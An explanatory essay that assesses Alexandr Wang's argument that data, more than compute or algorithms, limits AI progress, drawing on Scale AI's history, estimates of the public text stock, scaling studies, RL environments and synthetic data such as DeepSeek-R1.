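# Scale AI's argument that data is the bottleneck for AI progress

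## What is Scale AI's argument about data?

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells training data and model testing to AI developers, businesses and governments. Alexandr Wang founded it in 2016, after leaving the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at the end of his first year, and ran it until 2025. From 2023 to 2025, Wang argued in interviews, blog posts and testimony to Congress that AI developers were running short of useful data, and that the pace of progress would depend on how much of it people could deliberately produce. The argument also promoted Scale's business, since the company sold such data. That doesn't make the argument false, and outsiders can check some of its claims.

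### The company and its customers

Scale began by organising people to label images for driverless cars. The software in such a car learns to recognise cyclists, for example, from thousands of images in which people have outlined them. Scale later worked on language models. In *Scale's Series F*, a post announcing a $1 billion funding round, Wang (2024) wrote that Scale had worked with OpenAI on the first experiments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on GPT-2, an early language model. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. According to Scale, this work continued through to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

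Scale's customers also included the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps University, according to Stars and Stripes (2023), which reported that in May 2023 Scale became the first AI company with a large language model on a classified network. The model, Donovan, summarises intelligence for commanders. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, his written testimony for a House hearing, Wang (2025) said that by 2024 Scale was paying out nearly $500 million a year through a marketplace of several hundred thousand workers.

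In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. The shares are non-voting, and the price valued Scale at $29 billion, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese news brief. Wang left to run Meta's AI work but is still Scale's chairman. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, recounts that several longtime clients, including direct competitors of Meta, then paused their business with Scale. Scale has since turned towards building AI applications for companies and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported in July that applications were on track to overtake the data business within 18 months. In early December 2026 Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that makes data for the leading labs, but said it was still investing in that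 business.

All this is poor evidence for or against Wang's argument. A lab that competes with Meta has reason to keep its training plans away from a company that Meta half owns, even if it values data highly. Faisal also reports that the biggest labs now do more of their data work themselves, which they probably wouldn't do if data had stopped mattering.

### How a language model learns

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large amount of mostly public text. This takes a lot of computation, or compute. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The pre-trained model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it may continue a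 question with more questions instead of answering it.

Post-training makes the model useful. Developers give it worked examples to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), collect people's preferences between its answers (RLHF), or give it graded tasks and adjust it towards the attempts that score well (reinforcement learning, or RL).

Wang bases much of his argument on post-training. He explained it most fully in mid-2024, in ChinaTalk's *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, an interview with Jordan Schneider. Wang said that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022 and that nobody had since produced a pre-trained model that massively outperformed it. He said all the progress since then had come from post-training, which depends on what Scale calls frontier data, meaning complex material made for the most advanced models, such as experts' reasoning and records of long tasks.

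### The argument as a set of premises

An early form of the argument goes back to Wang (2022), in *Data Is the New Code*, a talk at Stanford on why better AI systems need better data. Put together from his later interviews and posts, it runs like this:

1. AI progress needs three inputs: compute, algorithms and data.
2. Developers have used nearly all the suitable public text, and people produce new text too slowly to keep up. (The industry's name for this point is the data wall.)
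3. A model needs data that shows a skill in order to learn that skill.
4. Nobody ever recorded much of the reasoning that experts do at work.
5. So somebody has to produce that data deliberately, and in large quantities.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI progress depends on the three inputs. Wang expects a data shortage because of scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's error and its size, training data and compute. Bigger models need more text to make good use of their size, and the supply of text does not grow to match. How much text is left has to be estimated separately.

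The most distinctive part of the argument is the claim that much reasoning goes unrecorded. Wang gives the example of a developer who wants a model that can do a financial analyst's job. The developer can get analysts' spreadsheets, but most of the reasoning behind them, including the assumptions tried and dropped, is not in any dataset. Wang made the same point about agents, models that carry out a series of actions with software tools, in *Unlocking AI's Future*, an interview with a partner at the investment firm a16z (George and Wang, 2024). He said that no agent really worked yet, partly because the internet held no pool of agent data. People move between programs, hit errors and go back all day, but almost none of this leaves a usable record.

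The argument describes two largely separate shortages. The data wall is a shortage of bulk text for pre-training, while the missing expert reasoning is a shortage of data for post-training. A web ten times larger would still contain few records of an accountant working across five programs, and such records could not necessarily replace web text if it ran out. The conclusion that somebody must produce expert data rests on premises 3 and 4, though the data wall makes it more urgent.

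Scale's $500 million of payments in 2024 would have bought 50 billion tokens, on the generous assumption that all of it went to original writing at $10 an hour and 1,000 tokens an hour. A large pre-training run uses ten trillion tokens or more, so a year of the whole marketplace would supply at most about 0.5% of one run. Expert data therefore can't replace public text in volume, and if it matters, it is because a small amount of it does something that web text can't.

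How far expert data can improve a model depends on whether post-training can add new abilities, a question that Wang raised himself on ChinaTalk and acknowledged was hotly debated. Some researchers think post-training only brings out abilities that a model already has from pre-training. If they are right, expert data can improve a model only up to a limit, and raising that limit takes another, bigger pre-training run. Wang leaned towards the view that post-training GPT-4 might go much of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.

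Premise 3 is also looser than it looks. Wang's list of things to produce includes RL environments, which are game-like settings where a model practises and a grader scores its attempts. The model learns from those attempts without a human ever showing it the skill. Wang replies that human experts have to build the environments. That may be true, but it stretches "data that shows the skill" to cover any human contribution to training, and a premise that broad could hardly be false.

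### Two claims that share the word "bottleneck"

Wang often calls data the bottleneck, and the word needs a definition before anyone can test the claim. Take it to mean the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would raise performance most. Let $P(C, D)$ be a model's performance given compute $C$ and data $D$, with algorithms fixed. Data is a tighter limit than compute when

$$P(C, 2D) > P(2C, D),$$

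that is, when doubling the data helps more than doubling the compute. For data to be the bottleneck outright, it has to win the same comparison against better algorithms.

Comparing the effects of doubling each input is only one way to identify the bottleneck. A lab with a budget cares more about how much progress the next million dollars would buy. This test can give a different result, because doubling a modest set of expert examples costs far less than doubling a data centre. The answer can also vary by skill and from year to year.

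Wang makes a weak claim and a strong one, sometimes within the same hour. The weak claim is that data matters alongside compute and algorithms, and that neglecting it slows progress. The strong claim is that data now limits progress more than compute or algorithms do.

The funding post makes only the weak claim that data is one of "three fundamental pillars", which Wang doesn't rank. On ChinaTalk he went further, saying that "we are fundamentally bottlenecked by the production of frontier data" and by the production of environments for RL. Later in the same conversation, when discussing how soon AGI might arrive, he returned to the weak claim, saying "You need all the pillars to come up together". When discussing Chinese chip production, he said that the real bottleneck in the medium term was electric power. These remarks are consistent if power limits compute and data limits what compute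 can achieve, but "data is the bottleneck" summarizes only part of what he said.

The bluntest wording comes from the podcast 20VC (2024) rather than from Wang. In the title of its June episode with him, 20VC called data, not compute, the bottleneck to the performance of foundation models (large general-purpose models), and in the show notes it asked why data is "the single largest bottleneck". Because hosts write titles to attract listeners, the interview with ChinaTalk is better evidence that Wang held the strong view.

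In his interview with George, Wang gave an intermediate version of the argument, which may be the best one. He said that for many of the abilities developers want, "the biggest blocker is actually a lack of data". This claim is about particular skills, so compute could still be the tighter limit for some other skill or for models in general. Wang also said in the interview that algorithms needed a lot of innovation and that research was about to matter more.

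The five premises support the weak claim and give decent support to the skill-by-skill claim. They don't support the strong claim, because none of them compares data with other inputs. Someone could accept that experts' reasoning is missing and should be produced, and still think that doubling compute would do more. Wang comes closest to a comparison when he observes that progress after GPT-4 came from post-training. But post-training methods also improved over those years, so his observation doesn't show how much of the progress came from the data.

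### How a data foundry works

Scale uses the term "data foundry" for an organisation that produces training data in industrial quantities, after the foundries that manufacture computer chips. The funding post lists three principles for a data foundry: data abundance, frontier data, and measurement and evaluation. In practice the work is a loop that starts with measurement, although Wang tends to list it last.

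The foundry starts by finding out what a model cannot do. Wang told George that for years the industry had added more data and then checked how good the model was. Now developers would have to "get pretty scientific" about where a model fails and which data would fix it. His example from September 2024 was using several tools in a row. The best models at the time could look something up, write a short program, or draw a chart, but they did very badly when asked to do one after another.

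The foundry then commissions data to address that gap. In the tool example, a skilled person does the whole task and records every step, including the wrong turns and how they noticed them. Some of the data is hybrid, meaning that a model generates it with people involved to keep the quality up. Some takes the form of RL environments. Wang gave a smaller role to purely synthetic data, which a model generates alone.

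The developer then post-trains the model on the new material and measures it again. The second measurement should use fresh tasks, because if the training data contains the test questions or near copies of them (known as contamination), the score will rise whether or not the model has learned anything general. Once the gap has closed, the developer moves on to the next weakness.

Wang says little in his interviews about how much each turn of this loop improves a model. On ChinaTalk, Schneider imagined feeding a model thousands of judgments from fighter pilots or intelligence analysts, and asked whether it would then be 50 to 100% better at that use. "Exactly," said Wang. Neither of them mentioned an experiment, so the figure is best taken as an illustration.

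A foundry differs from an ordinary research team with a few hired experts in the volume of data it produces. "Abundance is not the default; it's a choice," Wang wrote. In the a16z interview, he called producing frontier data one of the great human projects of the age and compared it to an internet that people would run in order to produce data, rather than one that yields data as a by-product.

### The version for governments

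On 18 July 2023 Wang testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee about AI in war. He said everyone in the Department of Defense needed to understand that data is "the ammunition in an AI war". That October he told Stars and Stripes that data is "the ammunition of AI warfare".

The transcript of the hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), gives the reasoning behind the slogan. American military hardware generates more than 22 terabytes of data a day, and most of it goes to waste on hard drives that are later overwritten or left in a closet. Commercial chatbots have been trained on essentially no military data, so they would do poorly on military problems. Wang wanted every service's data labeled for training and stored in one central repository, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office already had a legal mandate to set up.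 "Data supremacy" was one of five items in his plan, along with more spending, testing, new flagship projects and a better-trained workforce.

This argument differs from the one about experts because the Pentagon has the data but loses it, whereas the financial analyst's reasoning was never written down. The remedy is therefore mostly storage and labelling, and Scale already had a business labelling data for the US government.

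The 22-terabyte figure is somewhat suspect because it measures the volume of data, not its usefulness. When David George of a16z later asked Wang about the vast amounts of data big companies hold, Wang thought a lot of it was probably irrelevant to transforming the business and some of it was "hyper-valuable". The same is presumably true of a day's output from a fleet of aircraft and trucks. Wang's narrower claim about military data is more convincing. Asked whether China's surveillance of its own citizens would give it an edge, he said such data would be of very limited help with military problems, for which military data was orders of magnitude more useful. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was testifying beside him and agreed. Kitchen was less worried than Wang about data in the wider race, because the new models drew on the open internet, and because synthetic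 data might in time reduce China's advantage.

A year later, Wang expanded the proposal in an interview with ChinaTalk. He suggested a national AI data repository, shared by leading labs and universities, to which the country's many PhDs would volunteer their expertise. If AGI seemed close, he added, maybe some of it "gets drafted". The phrase "a Manhattan project for data" comes from the interview's introduction; Wang used the comparison for AI as a whole.

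On 9 April 2025, Wang asked the House Committee on Energy and Commerce for a National AI Data Reserve, a central hub holding all relevant government data that every agency's AI programmes could draw on. Despite the similar name, this was closer to the 2023 idea than to the ChinaTalk one. Wang also asked Congress to make all government data "AI-ready", build shared data infrastructure, and encourage private investment in data, perhaps with tax credits. He warned that, by Scale's own analysis, China was spending billions of dollars a year on AI-ready data, and that it had announced seven data annotation bases in cities including Chengdu and Datong.

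Wang made the strong claim most forcefully in his testimony, where he said that the country that wins on data "will almost certainly win the AI race". But he also told the committee that the race was close, with China ahead on data, the United States ahead on compute and the two tied on algorithms. If data almost entirely decides the outcome, China should have been ahead overall. A close race fits the weak claim better, because under that claim an advantage in compute can offset a deficit in data.

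There is little sign of the reserve as Wang described it. In August, the law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of federal AI legislation listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent. The tracker is selective, so this is only weak evidence that nothing happened. Parts of the idea did reach Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Government to Ready Data for AI Firms in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Ted Budd and Andy Kim under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines for making government data ready for AI, and the White House science office would have agencies apply them. The bill matches Wang's request for AI-ready data but leaves out the central hub. A separate proposal, the CREATE AI Act, would give researchers and students computing power, curated datasets and a data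 commons, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. It builds on a pilot that the National Science Foundation launched in 2024, before Wang's testimony.

Scale's own advice to governments has since shifted. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a November 2026 post on the company's blog, Mohamed tells agencies that their most important decision is how much of an AI system to build, buy or blend.

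## Is AI progress limited by data or by compute?

AI developers have probably not run out of public text yet, though some may be close. Past progress is much better evidence for Wang's weak claim, that data matters, than for his strong claim, that data is now the tightest limit on progress.

### How much text does a training run need?

Pre-training takes about six floating-point operations per token for each parameter, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of text, the compute is therefore

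$$C = 6ND.$$

According to a rule of thumb from 2022, a developer gets the best model from a fixed amount of compute ($C$) by training on about 20 tokens ($D$) per parameter ($N$). Substituting $N = D/20$ into the standard estimate $C = 6ND$ gives $C = 0.3D^2$, so a run with 100 times the compute needs only 10 times the text.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public text at around 300 trillion tokens. Training a single model on all of it, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. That is about 54 times the compute of the largest known training run as of July 2026, xAI's Grok 4, which used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

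But many developers go well past 20 tokens per parameter. A small model that trains for longer is cheaper to run afterwards, which matters a lot to a company with millions of users. If a developer uses $k$ tokens per parameter, the compute is $6D^2/k$, and the stock runs out sooner:

| Tokens per parameter | Text for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute that uses up 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
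| 20 | 41 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 100 | 91 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 600 | 224 trillion | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2,000 | 408 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) takes the ratio of 600 from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. The 2,000 comes from a Dwarkesh Podcast post by Patel and Han (2026), who say that frontier models train on up to 100 times the text that the 2022 rule prescribes. That is probably too high for the largest runs. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family trained on nearly 100 times the prescribed amount of text, but the 70-billion-parameter model trained on only 10 times as much as prescribed. Leading labs mostly keep these numbers secret, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies to those labs' models.

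### How much text is there?

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index contains 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central estimates imply about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each estimate, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

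They then kept only the 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text that they judged good enough to train on, and multiplied what was left by three to five because a model can be trained on the same text several times. The result is the 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion in Epoch AI's summary of the paper. Because that figure includes repetition, the amount of distinct text behind it is roughly 60 to 100 trillion tokens.

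The largest training sets of 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens. At the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens, the estimated stock of public text, in about four years. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this trend with a projection based on compute and estimated that training sets would use up the stock in 2028 (the median), within a range of 2026 to 2032. Training on more tokens per parameter would bring the date forward by about a year. Private messages and social media could raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but at these growth rates that would delay the date by only a year and a half.

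This forecast dates from June 2024 and replaced an earlier one. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. The later version drew on two findings from 2023: carefully filtered web text can be better training data than hand-picked sources, and training on the same text several times is nearly as good as training on new text. Both made the existing text last longer, and similar discoveries could delay the date again. Villalobos and colleagues thought the industry would probably find a way around the shortage.

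The allowance for repeats has held up well. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on the same text for up to 16 passes and compared them with models that saw only fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

passes, which is roughly five at 20 tokens per parameter and eight at 100. At that point the whole training run is worth about three to four and a half times a single pass, close to what Villalobos and colleagues had assumed.

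Chai and Xiong also found a limit beyond which more compute made the model worse. With half a billion distinct tokens, their fitted curves put the best result at a 164-million-parameter model and 5.3 passes. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, likewise found that the error of 300-million-parameter models rose again after too many passes over 200 million tokens. At this limit, Wang's strong claim is true of pre-training, because doubling the text helps and doubling the compute does harm. The table suggests that the largest runs haven't reached it, unless their developers use very high ratios of text to parameters.

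### Did pre-training stall after GPT-4?

Wang thought the gains from adding compute had already stalled. His evidence was that GPT-4 still had no clearly better successor "despite just way more compute expenditure", according to Deciphr AI's notes on his 20VC interview. In late 2024 he told a conference that the industry seemed to have "hit a wall on pre-training", though not on AI progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on stage later that day that he saw no reason to expect a slowdown, according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*.

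Wang was right that there was a pause, but a shortage of text wasn't the only possible cause. Until then, each generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that GPT-4 took about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips and 90 to 100 days. A run 100 times larger would have needed some 800,000 of the newer H100 chips for months. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve customers. The industry had spent more on compute overall, but training a GPT-4 successor with roughly 100 times its compute, which would have revealed a wall, was out of reach.

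From late 2024, labs also put compute into reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to train a pre-trained model on hard problems. For a while this gave gains comparable to those from more pre-training, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a passage on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) that the scaling wall was real "in a very narrow sense", since bigger models were gaining less on hard tests, but said the new techniques meant that scaling was continuing. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pre-training compute than its predecessor.

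The best evidence for Wang's claim came after he made it. GPT-4.5, a larger pre-trained model that OpenAI released in February 2025, was widely seen as a disappointment, and Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself rated it below a smaller Anthropic model at coding. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any model before it, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. These cases suggest that increasing scale had come to bring little improvement for the resources used. But they are evidence against adding more web text as much as against adding more compute, and some observers blamed Grok 4's result on weaker algorithms. The cases fit Wang's view that quality now matters more than quantity, but they don't show that data limited progress more than compute did.

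Reasoning training ended whatever pause there was in AI progress, and the chip shortage has since eased. Lee (2025) calculated that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. However, Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP before 2027. It is still unknown whether pre-training at 100 times the scale of GPT-4 would stop yielding significant gains.

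### How much of past progress came from data?

Patel and Han tried to measure data's share of AI progress directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and one public text collection. They trained models from scratch on combinations of recipes and collections, with compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

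They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and calculated the compute-efficiency gain, which is how many times less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to reach the same score. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the gain was 12.0 times from six years of better data and 3.7 times from six years of better models.

The two gains overlap. If they were independent, they would multiply to 44, but Patel and Han's figure for both improvements together is 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15. Assuming both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, someone who already had the 2025 text would get only 1.25 times more from the 2025 recipe. Someone who already had the recipe would get about 4 times more from the text, barely above the 3.7 that the recipe gave on its own. So data contributes more in either order, but its lead would be large if the text came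 first and very small if the recipe did.

The experiment also tested data quite different from what Scale sells. Most of the newer collections are selections from the same Common Crawl, and none of the gain came from paying experts to write new text. Patel and Han say they did not investigate expert-made or synthetic data. Their benchmarks might not have shown a benefit from such data anyway. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because the benchmark questions were in ordinary web prose.

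The experiment was also small, with its largest runs using 50 million times less compute than Grok 4. Data quality matters a lot for small models because they have little capacity, and Patel and Han expect that a large model can absorb much more low-quality data. They also think model research mainly helped by making very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory, which an experiment at $10^{19}$ FLOP can't measure.

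The result is decent evidence for Wang's weak claim but not for the strong one, because it compares data with model design and leaves out the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute growth delivers a 12-fold gain in about 18 months, while data took six years to do the same.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to estimate how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, depended on its training compute, release period and developer. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top scorers at the start and end of the period. Improvements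 shared across the field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

This is the most serious evidence against the strong claim, but it doesn't separate compute from the amount of training data. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so every extra token of text counts as compute. At a constant ratio of text to parameters, 5,000 times the compute means about 70 times the text. Better datasets count towards the developer's "secret sauce" or the field's shared progress. The regression can therefore show that scale mattered more than technique, but not that chips mattered more than data, because scale includes both.

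The compute figures for large proprietary models are also uncertain. They are outside estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5, about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, is eight times the largest run Epoch AI knows of. If that estimate were lowered to Epoch AI's maximum, compute would still account for most of the progress, based on the regression's slope. Mertens and colleagues also got similar results when they dropped the doubtful models. A bigger limitation is that they left out reasoning models and their data end in March 2025. This excludes most of the period in which post-training data, the kind Wang cares about, could have made the largest difference.

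### Do large models need carefully chosen text?

Mohri and colleagues give a reason to discount Patel and Han's 12.0 at the frontier. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, and on what remained of those samples after standard filters. The strictest filter removed 98% of a sample of 670 million tokens. Small models did better with filtered text from that sample, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered sample for enough passes. Some models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

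Reaching this crossover takes much more compute for larger samples. For a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict it will occur near $10^{30}$ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run. They acknowledge that filtering should still help until then. Their experiments cover only pre-training, so they don't show whether a model needs expert data afterwards.

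Other researchers disagree about how fast the value of filtering declines. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi and colleagues, 2025) found that the best filter keeps a larger share of documents as compute grows, rising from the top 3% towards a predicted 10 to 30% at $10^{23}$ FLOP. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang and colleagues) reports better results from up to ten passes over strictly filtered text than from one pass over a collection ten times larger. This contradicts Mohri and colleagues' result less than it appears to, because they also allowed many passes over the unfiltered text.

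If Mohri and colleagues are right, the data wall is further off than the estimate of 300 trillion tokens suggests. Villalobos and colleagues excluded 60 to 90% of web text because they judged its quality too low. Including all of it would make the stock 2.5 to 10 times larger. Because training compute grows with the square of the amount of text, a run that used the whole stock would need 6 to 100 times more compute. These figures are upper limits, since much of the added text would be worth less than the average token. Even so, a larger stock weakens the data-wall premise in Wang's argument, though it does not affect his point that experts' reasoning was never written down.

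### Why the shares are hard to separate

Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) explains why no study has settled the question. Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by how much less compute a newer model needs for the same ability. Ho's best guess is that this compute falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. People call this "algorithmic progress", but it includes all progress not explained by compute, including any from better data.

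Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a million-fold gain, yet their designs are not that different. One explanation is better data. Ho credits the best version of this argument to Beren Millidge. Millidge says developers moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well, and pay data companies enormous sums for it.

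The other explanation is that some algorithms help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Extending the curves to $10^{23}$ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although that means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. If this explanation is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as compute grows.

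The categories also overlap. One of the two largest gains in those experiments came from the 2022 rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which counts as an algorithmic improvement but consists of giving a model of a given size more text. A small model trained on data written by a large one looks very efficient because the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the large one. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites efficiency gains of 6 to 9 times from data work and argues that open projects should put at least 80% of their development compute into it. A lab that did this would be using compute to improve its data, so doubling one input would no longer leave the other fixed.

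Ho thinks both explanations are important but isn't sure that even together they fully account for the progress. He leans towards data for the past year, because abilities rose without much growth in training compute, and an algorithm that needs scale can't explain that. This is the nearest thing to support for Wang's strong claim. But developers publish little about how much compute they use in post-training, and Patel and Han, who left post-training out of their experiment, say that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

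## Does the missing data have to come from human experts?

Much of the missing data doesn't have to come from human experts. When software can check an answer, a model can learn the reasoning by trial and error, and people only need to supply the problem and the check. In law or medicine, there is often no simple check, so developers still depend on experts' judgment, although models now help apply it.

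### How does an expert's hour become training data?

The simplest method is a demonstration. An accountant closes a set of books and writes down every step, and the developer trains the model to predict those steps token by token.

In RLHF, an expert picks the better of two answers instead. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, which gives each answer a score $r$, so that the chance of an expert preferring answer A to answer B is

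$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Training then pushes the main model towards answers with high scores. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature on the data industry, calls these preferences a crude signal. A choice doesn't record which part of the answer was better, or why.

A marking scheme, or rubric, records why an answer gets the score it does. A lawyer might write that a memo earns three points for noticing that the deadline to sue has passed, and loses two for relying on a case that a higher court overturned. Another model can then use the rubric to mark any number of memos.

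Experts can also build a task with an automatic grader inside an RL environment. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo describes start-ups that hire specialists in medicine, law and software and build copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel. In a copy of an accounting program, the task might be to find an invoice entered twice, and a script would check the closing balance.

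An hour of an expert's time can produce much more training data if it is spent building a gradable task rather than giving a demonstration. Mercor, one of Scale's main rivals, pays experts up to $200 an hour, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*. At that rate, an hour-long demonstration costs $200 and yields one example for the model to copy. Suppose a task with a grader takes ten hours to build and costs $2,000. If the model attempts it 1,000 times, each scored attempt costs the developer $2 in expert time.

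Now suppose 200 of the attempts succeed. A common training method gives each attempt a weight,

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where $r$ is now 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets a weight of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely.

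The compute for these attempts also costs money. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, 1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each would cost $100. If each attempt ran to a million tokens, as a long office task might, the bill would be $5,000, more than the expert's. So compute can reduce the amount of expert work needed, but the price rises with the length of the task.

This only works when the model succeeds sometimes. If its chance of success is one in 10,000, then 1,000 attempts will probably all fail, every attempt will get a weight of zero, and the model will learn nothing. A few demonstrations can get it started. The weights are also zero once the model succeeds every time, so tasks stop being useful for training as models improve. Will Depue, who argues for a huge data-collection effort in his essay *A Stargate for Data*, thinks labs are quickly running out of hard tasks for RL.

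### Can a model learn to reason without demonstrations?

The Chinese lab DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a pre-trained model can get better at maths without human experts showing it how to solve the problems. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the lab trained a model called R1-Zero on problems in fields like maths and programming, without worked solutions. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers, for code that passed its tests, and for setting out its reasoning separately from its answer. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school maths competition, the model's score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%.

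During training, R1-Zero began to write much longer reasoning, check its own steps and go back when an approach failed. Wang thought people would have to produce this sort of material, but the model could produce it for problems with checkable answers.

People still wrote problems and answers, as well as most of the pre-training text, which contains plenty of worked mathematics. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek began training R1, the version it meant people to use, with thousands of readable examples. Many of them were model outputs that people had cleaned up, which Wang would call hybrid data.

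### Is synthetic data a one-time boost?

Wang told ChinaTalk in 2024 that synthetic data is, by and large, "a one-time bump on top of all of your preexisting real data". He thought it might triple the amount of data, but that after that a developer would be repeating the same things with no new information. He said the best approach was a mixture of human and synthetic data.

He has a point about synthetic text that only rewrites existing text. If the ratio of text to parameters stays fixed, tripling the stock of text would allow a training run with nine times the compute. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so that would cover about 16 months of growth at that rate.

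The claim is much weaker when something outside the model checks what it writes, because the check adds information. If an attempt has a chance $p$ of success, learning the result gives on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. At a success rate of 20%, 1,000 independent attempts give up to about 720 bits. At 99% they give about 80. Each task therefore does provide a limited boost, as Wang said, but a developer can get another one from a new task.

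DeepSeek's paper shows what checked synthetic data can do. The lab assembled about 800,000 training examples, including roughly 600,000 reasoning examples that a model, rather than human experts, had written and that DeepSeek had filtered for quality. It then trained smaller models to imitate them. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size trained with RL instead scored 47%. But the smaller model was copying skill that a larger one already had, so this method alone doesn't explain how the best model gets better.

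### Did agents fail for lack of data?

The record since September 2024 mostly supports the explanation Wang gave George. Vendors have built many simulated workplaces, and Depue attributes much of the past year's visible progress to custom tasks and environments, along with carefully collected text.

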